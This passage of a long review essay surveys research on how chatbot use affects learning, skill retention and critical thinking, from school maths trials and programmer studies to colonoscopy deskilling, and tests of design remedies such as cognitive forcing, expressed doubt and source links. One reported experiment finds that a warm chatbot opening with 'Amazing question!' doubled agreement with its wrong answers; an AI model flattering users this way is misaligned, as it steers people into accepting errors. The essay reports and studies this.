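Adults paid to do fractions learned them years ago, but schoolchildren who miss practice on a new topic might never learn it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023.

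Some students practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the practice results, and KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the tutor group's test results.

| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
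|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 48% better | 127% better |
| Later test without AI | 17% worse | About the same |

These are relative changes, so a student who would have scored 60 marks after practising alone would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Both chatbots used GPT-4, which suggests the damage came from the kind of help students got. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch.

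GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but students who used it did no better on the test than students who practised alone, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that GPT Tutor was a great success and that GPT Base was helping too.

It may not matter much that GPT-4 was an old model by 2026. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no reliable difference in students' learning between older and newer models. A more accurate chatbot would also give students less reason to work out a problem themselves.

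### Six weeks later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others used notes, books and ordinary web search. After 45 days, 85 of the 120 students took a surprise multiple-choice test of what they remembered. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right, and the other group got 68.5%.

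The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, 3.2 hours instead of 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5, which Barcaui interprets as harm beyond the effect of studying less. The adjusted comparison is less reliable than the original one, because students' study time depended partly on whether they had ChatGPT. Neither comparison accounts for the benefit of the time saved. A student with other exams that week might gladly give up 11 points on a surprise test to save 2.6 hours.

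Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the students took no test right after studying, and Barcaui's forgetting curves rest on the assumption that everyone began at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. The test also covered a list of topics, although each student had presented only one, so it is unclear how much of it measured memory of their own research.

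Nobody checked whether Barcaui's comparison group avoided AI, and people in such groups often don't. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in an early trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. If using ChatGPT harms memory, secret users in Barcaui's comparison group would have made the study understate the harm.

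### Programmers with an unfamiliar tool

For their main study, Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and watched screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the chatbot averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site.

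The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help more of them finish. All 26 programmers with the chatbot completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the chatbot had run into and fixed more errors, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

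Shen and Tamkin also sorted the chatbot users by how they worked.

| What the programmers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Had the chatbot write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
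| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no chatbot. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, some people evidently used a chatbot and learned about as much as the average person working alone. Two of them had the chatbot write the code first. They differed from those who handed over everything only in that they asked about the code afterwards.

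None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so deskilling can't explain their low scores. They completed the task without learning the skill it would normally have taught them.

### The same facts, already put together

The woman with the boiler wants to understand heat pumps well enough to choose one, or perhaps to advise her sister, rather than to practise a skill. Would she know less after reading the chatbot's four paragraphs than after reading the ten web pages, even if both gave the same facts?

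Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, compared learning from the two sources in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In another, 1,979 people typed one query and got the same results either as linked websites or as a single summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, so that both groups used the same company's search engine.

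People who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and varied less from person to person. In a separate comparison, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the raters found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

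The experiment that kept the facts the same comes closest to testing Nguyen's worry about ready-made coherence, because only the work of putting them together changed. Its findings fit his idea that a clear account makes people stop sooner. But a summary also takes less time to read than several websites, so a shorter session doesn't prove that anyone stopped too soon. Readers of the websites also had to open pages, compare them and decide what mattered, and any of that effort could have helped them learn, however clear the pages were.

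The experiments also measured knowledge indirectly, through people's own reports and the advice they wrote. Someone may write three lines about gardening because she knows little or because she has little interest in writing more, particularly when her pay doesn't depend on quality. A gardening test with questions about problems that neither the websites nor the summary covered would measure understanding more directly.

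An overloaded person may also want to do less work. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment in which people researched a subject with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported a lower cognitive load but explored the subject in less depth. A chatbot's summary can therefore be a relief to someone who only needs an answer but inadequate for someone who needs to understand the subject.

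### When people learn more with AI

Other randomised studies have found that AI improves learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help were not reliably larger than those from help written by human tutors. A clear explanation from a language model therefore does not always prevent people from learning.

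This result looks like the opposite of what Bastani and colleagues found with GPT Base, but the ChatGPT text in the hints study was part of a tutoring system, so students couldn't ask the chatbot to do whatever they liked. The effect also depends on what the AI replaces. An explanation helps a student who is stuck, because she would learn little by staring at the problem, but a student who could have found the answer in five minutes misses that practice if she asks for it.

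*GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, from gentic.news, describes another trial, which used GPT-4o to choose problems suited to each high school student. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Language models can also help students by advising their human tutors. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports on one such system, Tutor CoPilot, which gave tutors advice during lessons. With it, 66% of students passed their lesson tests, compared with 62% without it, but the researchers found no improvement in end-of-year exams.

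*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 students in total. The aids raised knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation on average, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Results varied so much between trials that they estimated a new trial could find anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88).

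Using a chatbot for work rather than teaching doesn't always lower later scores either. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people investigated the cause of a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse, and people with less education did modestly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so people could answer by remembering what the assistant had found. The researchers avoid calling this learning because nobody had to solve a new problem alone.

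### Practised skills and reasoning in general

In each experiment where chatbot users later scored lower, the test covered the same kind of material they had practised, such as fractions or, for programmers, Trio. None of these researchers tested whether chatbot users also became worse at unrelated kinds of reasoning. There is therefore good evidence that copying a chatbot's answers can stop people from learning what they are working on, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse at reasoning in general.

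Cash and colleagues point out that practising one mental task does little for others, so the damage may well stay narrow. Narrow losses can still be serious. A student who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, and a programmer who can't find faults in code has to trust whatever the chatbot writes.

Giving up sooner would be a more general harm, because almost any difficult problem requires persistence. But Liu, Christian and colleagues measured persistence only on more problems of the same kind, minutes after the help ended, and the difference wasn't reliable in their largest experiment. A better test would let one group use a chatbot for fractions, take it away, and bring both groups back the next day for word puzzles that neither had practised. If the chatbot users still gave up sooner, missed practice at fractions could not be the reason.

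## What studies of long-term use show

Many of those experiments ended after a single session, and the longest tested people about six weeks later, but the worry about chatbots is about years of use. Several studies cover months or years, but most did not randomly assign people to use AI, so researchers have to work out whether AI or something else explains any change.

### Doctors before and after AI

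The most direct evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software draws a box around anything suspicious in the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

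Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors still did some examinations without the software after it was introduced, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before and after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

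Unlike the programmers who had never used Trio, these doctors already had the skill, so a real fall would count as deskilling. But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without the software. The fall remained after they adjusted for other factors, but the later patients may still have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have been as good as ever at recognising an adenoma but searched less thoroughly because they were used to software that searched with them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention earlier research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had the software. If the doctors had only lost the habit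 of searching thoroughly, they might recover it faster than they would recover lost knowledge.

Pedersen and colleagues' own study fits that idea. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
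|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably worse at the end than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors finished lower, five higher and two about the same. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using it.

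The Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software hadn't improved their detection, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months on average between the first and last phases, and the practice they gained in that time could have hidden a loss. These figures also wouldn't show a tendency to miss polyps smaller than 5 mm.

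Two more studies found no deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, although doctors may also have improved with practice in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

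The software writes no prose, so fluency played no part in this. If the Polish result is right, relying on a machine can lower unaided performance regardless of how the machine presents its answers. That would support the last link in the chain, that repeated reliance leads to worse unaided performance, but not the first.

### Ten years of mathematics homework

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of chatbot use in 3.2 million records of students working on problems in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025. Some of the problems were word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot. Others were graph problems, which students answer by reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. A change in the students or the platform should affect both kinds, but chatbots should mainly affect the word problems.

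After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students spent progressively less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the difference reached 27% for college students, 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change. Newer chatbots can also read graphs and operate a web browser, so the comparison may understate how much students use chatbots.

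The researchers couldn't see whether anyone had used a chatbot, so they studied a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others unsupervised. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to those on graph problems over the eleven quarters.

| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change | 11.6% less |
| Odds of a right answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

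The first row is strong evidence that students use chatbots when unsupervised. If they had become faster at word problems themselves, they would have been faster under supervision too.

The supervised figure in the second row is the one about learning, and it is based on far less data (6,698 answers to 66 questions). A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer means a smaller fall in the share of right answers. If students used to get 60 word problems in 100 right, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting that by a quarter gives 1.125, or about 53 right out of 100, with a margin of error from 46 to just under 60. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random to see how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. It did so in about one shuffle in 18, or one in 37 when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

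Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make supervised results fall while unsupervised results rise, but two separate causes could also produce this pattern. Students could be copying from chatbots during unsupervised tests while something else lowers their supervised scores. The answers in the study begin in mid-2020, so all those from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic years. An 18-year-old who took the test in 2025 was about 13 when schools closed. If the disruption to schooling harmed students' reading more than their work with graphs, later students would do worse on word problems even if they had never used a chatbot.

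AI is still a likely cause, because students in the Turkish school experiment also did better in practice and worse on tests when researchers assigned the chatbot at random. The ALEKS records can't confirm this, since they don't follow the same students from homework to test. They also compare different students from year to year, so even if chatbots are the cause, the records would show that newer students had learned less, not that anyone had lost an ability.

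Fluency probably matters little here too. A student who pastes in a word problem needs only the final number and can skip the explanation, however well it reads. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there, but the finding that students copy answers to the platform's homework reflects poorly on the product.

### An hour of essays over four months

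For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 54 students to write with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, with a third in each group. Over four months, each student wrote three short essays while wearing a cap that recorded electrical signals from the brain. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, which is roughly how closely the signals from different parts of the brain are related. Connectivity was strongest in students who worked without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

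Those results describe people who are using a chatbot or have just used one. Only a fourth session tested what happened when students stopped using it. Eighteen students returned and swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users wrote alone and students who had worked alone used ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start.

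Over the four months, the ChatGPT group spent an hour writing with the chatbot for the study, in three 20-minute essays. That is too little to establish the effects of habitual use, and Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study cannot show them. She also said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that someone is engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

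The results of the fourth session have another likely explanation. Students wrote on a topic they had already covered, and the neuroscientist Adam Green points out that this may draw on different mental resources than writing on a new one. The researchers would have needed students who returned to an old topic with the same tool to separate the effect of the old topic from that of switching tools.

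In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, nearly three times the number who took part. The brain analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, that many tests would give about 50 false alarms even if the groups did not differ. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for this, but their critics could not tell how consistently.

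Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the paper by Kosmyna and colleagues. Its results section and discussion differ on which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. In the earlier sessions, students who used a search engine quoted about as well as those with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more help always means more harm. ChatGPT users may have struggled to quote their essays because they had written less of the text themselves. Kosmyna and colleagues did not vary how the chatbot wrote, so the study provides no evidence about fluency.

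### Asking people how they think

Surveys can reach people who have used chatbots in their own way for months or years. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Heavier users reported less reflection, less need to understand what they were studying and less critical thinking. The link with reflection was the strongest. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average on reflection.

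Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people to describe 936 times they had used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

None of these surveys can show that AI caused the difference, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use chatbots more. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the need for understanding as "a stable difference in what feels intellectually satisfying". If it is stable, it is more likely to influence students' AI use than to be changed by it. The researchers acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, though they also propose a cycle in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought.

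Another factor, such as age, may also affect both AI use and critical thinking. In Gerlich's survey, the youngest group used AI most and scored lowest on critical thinking, but younger people have also had less time to get an education, and people with more education tended to score higher.

People may not describe their own thinking accurately. A student who thinks critically may judge her thinking more harshly than one who doesn't. People's answers about their AI use are also doubtful. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

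Gerlich's figures also have problems. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 and another gives it as −0.68, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Nearly half the participants had doctorates, so they were not typical of the public. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But in the corrected paper, the table that should relate AI use to critical thinking has no row for AI use. Its figures for education and gender also match those for a different outcome, how much people engage in activities that need deep thought. It is hard to rely much on the results until someone resolves these discrepancies.

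Even if people are right that they made less effort, that does not show they have become less able. The woman with the boiler thought less about heat pumps than she would have with ten web pages, but she may be just as able to think about them. Lee and colleagues asked about effort on particular tasks and did not test what anyone could do without AI. Microsoft Research, some of whose staff worked on the survey, reports that people may review the AI's work less critically when they see a task as unimportant, and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. This is consistent with the earlier rule for when to check an answer.

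Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that people quickly accept answers that are fluent and seem complete. But they asked students about trust and use, and did not measure how fluent the answers were.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Earlier tools might show how likely a lasting loss is. Rismanchian and colleagues state, without giving data, that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines caused no decline in retained knowledge like the one they found. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of school students and found that using calculators did not hinder their mathematical skills. The comparison with chatbots has limits, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can solve a whole word problem.

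The evidence on search engines is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered fewer facts when they expected a computer to save them, a finding that became known as the Google effect. They also reported that hard questions made people think of computers. In 2018, a large project that repeated well-known social science experiments failed to reproduce this second result, but it did not repeat the memory experiment. That experiment shows only what people bothered to remember when they expected to have a record, not that their memory had become worse.

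Research on satellite navigation comes closer to what we want to know about chatbots because it has followed the same people's unaided performance over years, which no study of chatbots described here has done. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported tests of how well 50 drivers could find their way without satellite navigation. They retested 13 of them three years after the first tests, and those who had used it more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. But 13 drivers is a very small sample, and they chose how much to use the device. Any loss would also again come from lack of practice rather than fluent prose, since the device gives short instructions such as "turn left".

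### The trial that nobody has run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, concludes that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking skills. The caution is warranted because none of the long-term studies shows that months of chatbot use made anyone worse at reasoning in general.

A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or go without one for a year or more. Everyone would take supervised tests without AI at the start, at the end and again some months later, to see whether any loss lasted. The tests would cover skills that people had handed to the chatbot and kinds of reasoning they hadn't practised. A third group could use a chatbot that gave the same answers without explanations. If this group's abilities fell as far as those of the people who got explanations, lack of practice would be a better explanation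 than persuasive prose.

The trial would have to be large. If a year with a chatbot lowered reasoning scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number needed per group for that chance is roughly 16 ÷ *d*², where *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

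Some people in the comparison group would use chatbots in secret, as a quarter to a third of Shen and Tamkin's early participants did over a much shorter period. If 30% of them used chatbots as much as the chatbot group, the expected difference would shrink to 0.07 and each group would need nearly 3,300 people. The share of secret users might be much higher over a whole year. Researchers could instead pay a random half of a large group of regular users to cut down, then compare the two halves, including people who didn't comply. This would avoid a ban on chatbots, but it would measure the effect of using them less, not of never having used them.

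Children, who are still learning many of these skills, would need a separate trial. Researchers should also test people both with and without the chatbot, because someone who reasons slightly worse alone could still make better decisions overall if the chatbot is available and usually right.

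## Whether design and habits of use can prevent the harm

The third position is that the outcome depends on design and use. Its supporters can cite the Turkish school experiment, where a tutor that gave only hints avoided most of the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. In their view, the harm comes from getting a finished answer without effort and never finding out whether it was right. A chatbot could write just as fluently and still strengthen people's reasoning if it made them commit to a view first or pointed out weaknesses in its own answers.

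Many designers of AI systems think design can help prevent the harm. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft Research and a Max Planck Institute, build prompts that interrupt people before they accept an AI's work. Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to find ways to make models "augment rather than undermine human capabilities", and discuss how added friction and signs of uncertainty can affect people's reliance on AI.

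The claim that design and habits of use can prevent the harm is hard to refute while it stays general, because a supporter can blame any bad result on a bad design. A particular design is easier to test. It should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and the gain should be worth the effort. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, efforts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

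### Answering before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Sometimes its suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

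| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing also did not reliably improve their overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and 67% with forcing.

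That five-point loss could be chance, but if it is real, it matters more as AI improves. On these figures, forcing leads people to make 19 more correct choices per 100 when the AI is wrong and 5 fewer per 100 when it is right. The two effects cancel when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would add about four mistakes per hundred choices.

People found the forcing designs more complex but no more mentally demanding. Some evidence suggests that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, everyone got better at choosing the ingredient to replace, but only these people got reliably better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the AI's influence,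 particularly on people who enjoy such thinking less.

Hurry does not always defeat the technique, since Swaroop and colleagues' alien doctors overrelied less when they answered first, even with timers running.

### Questioning the chatbot's plan

People can't easily give their own answer first when they want a chatbot to write a long report. But many AI systems set out a plan before they start, and Ghosh and colleagues added prompts at this stage to make people think. If the woman with the boiler asked for a report on heating, one step might be to estimate her savings from the size of the house. With an "assumptions" prompt, she would have to identify what must be true for this step to work, such as good insulation. She would also pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed, in response to a "what-if" prompt.

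The researchers had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Each person saw an assumptions prompt, a what-if prompt, both or neither. According to the paper's summary, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". People who saw it did accept the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was reliable only against the what-if group, not against people who saw no prompt, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer.

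A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. It reverses the order of all four groups and makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although the raw scores show they were harder. The analysis may have counted mistakes as successes, in which case the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the assumptions prompt.

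The result on effort is clearer, since overall workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. *AI Watchdog* also mentions an experiment in which people judged claims better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. Short questions may therefore get people thinking without much extra effort, although the evidence that they prevent errors in long documents is weak.

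### Ten minutes or thirty

If thinking first takes time, it should help people who have time and may hurt those who don't. Zhi, Kumar and Lee tested this with 393 people in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents, including an official brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

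Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o only during the first third of their time, some only during the last third, and others throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for mistakes and repetition.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
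|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who started alone and got the chatbot late did worst, and reliably worse than those who had it from the start. About 38% of those who got it late said they couldn't use it effectively. With thirty minutes, people who started alone did best. The differences among the 30-minute groups were not individually reliable, but there was strong evidence that the effect of when people got the chatbot depended on how much time they had. Twenty extra minutes added nearly four points for people who got the chatbot late and less than one for those who had it only at the start.

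Getting the chatbot late also made essays more balanced. Among people given thirty minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those with no chatbot, but the gap between their numbers of arguments for and against the offer was smaller (3.4 instead of 4.4). Eight of them had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available, and then added about two in favour.

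We can learn little from this experiment about whether people accept a chatbot's errors, because the researchers never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in testing. Counting arguments also doesn't measure whether a decision was wise. Still, many of these remedies use up attention that overloaded people don't have, and this experiment is the most direct evidence on that problem. "Think first, then ask" seems to be good advice for someone with half an hour but bad advice for someone with ten minutes. The woman might sensibly ask the chatbot first between two meetings, but start with her own list of questions on a free Sunday. She may not notice if she chooses the wrong order, since people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with when they had the chatbot.

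### Admitting doubt

A chatbot that admits doubt reduces the work its users have to do, because it shows them where to focus their attention. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when a chatbot used phrases like "I'm not sure, but". The phrasing mattered, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) identifies first-person doubt as the kind that can lower reliance. The questions were medical, and participants could also search the web. According to *The Decision to Verify*, searching made them more accurate, but participants with AI still did worse overall than people without it.

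None of these accounts gives the effect on users' acceptance of right answers, which depends on where the doubts appear. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and expresses doubt about 20. If it picks the 20 at random, about two will be wrong and 18 right, so users who heed the warnings will mostly lose good advice. If the 20 include eight of the 10 wrong answers, a user who checks them all could catch most of the errors. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that models have some of the information needed to target their doubts this way.

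Marking the doubtful part of an answer may work even better. Catching errors usually takes extra time, but Spatharioti and colleagues' coloured passages are a rare exception.

### Links that few people open

In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Most people never clicked on a link, so the benefit evidently did not come mainly from reading the sources. *Is That Clear?* adds that sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

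*The Decision to Verify* examined how people check a chatbot's answers when checking is easy. Its 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. For each question, the chatbot first gave its own answer with working links, and a button beside it opened a web search. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants opened many ordinary web pages, but the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of them.

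Whether people checked an answer depended on the person and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Checking everything takes a lot of effort, and here it didn't clearly help. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, though those who consulted another AI were more accurate.

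The researchers chose questions with conflicting search results, so checking may work better on ordinary questions. But they cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. A link makes a source quicker to find, but the reader still has to judge the source.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a more ambitious idea called Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. The woman would get the case for a heat pump and the case for a new gas boiler. She would have to reach her own conclusion instead of adopting the chatbot's, but she would also have more to read.

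### Less charm

*The Decision to Verify* also tested wording. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. But people with the neutral chatbot were not reliably more accurate on these questions. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

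Warmth seemed to raise agreement with right answers about as much as with wrong ones, although the result for right answers fell just short of statistical significance. If it holds up, a cooler tone would make people less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. This would take no effort from users but do little to help them tell good answers from bad. Warmth had no reliable effect on whether people checked the answers.

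People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, so general suspicion had the same weakness as a cooler tone. Those who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not reliably worse when it was right, which is what a remedy should achieve. But the researchers did not teach anyone about chatbots, so we can't assume a course would have the same effect.

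### Hints, explanations and finished work

Extra effort can be worthwhile for students even when it prevents no errors, because they need the practice. Stanford University's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, reviews research relevant to schools. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

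This conclusion rests largely on comparing studies that also differed in their students, subjects and tools. Within one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with AI or with traditional resources. Those who used AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who used the AI mainly to draft an essay wrote better essays with it, but lost the advantage when they later wrote without it. These students had chosen how to use the AI, as had the people who asked for hints in Liu, Christian and colleagues' fractions experiment, so those who used it differently may also have differed in other ways.

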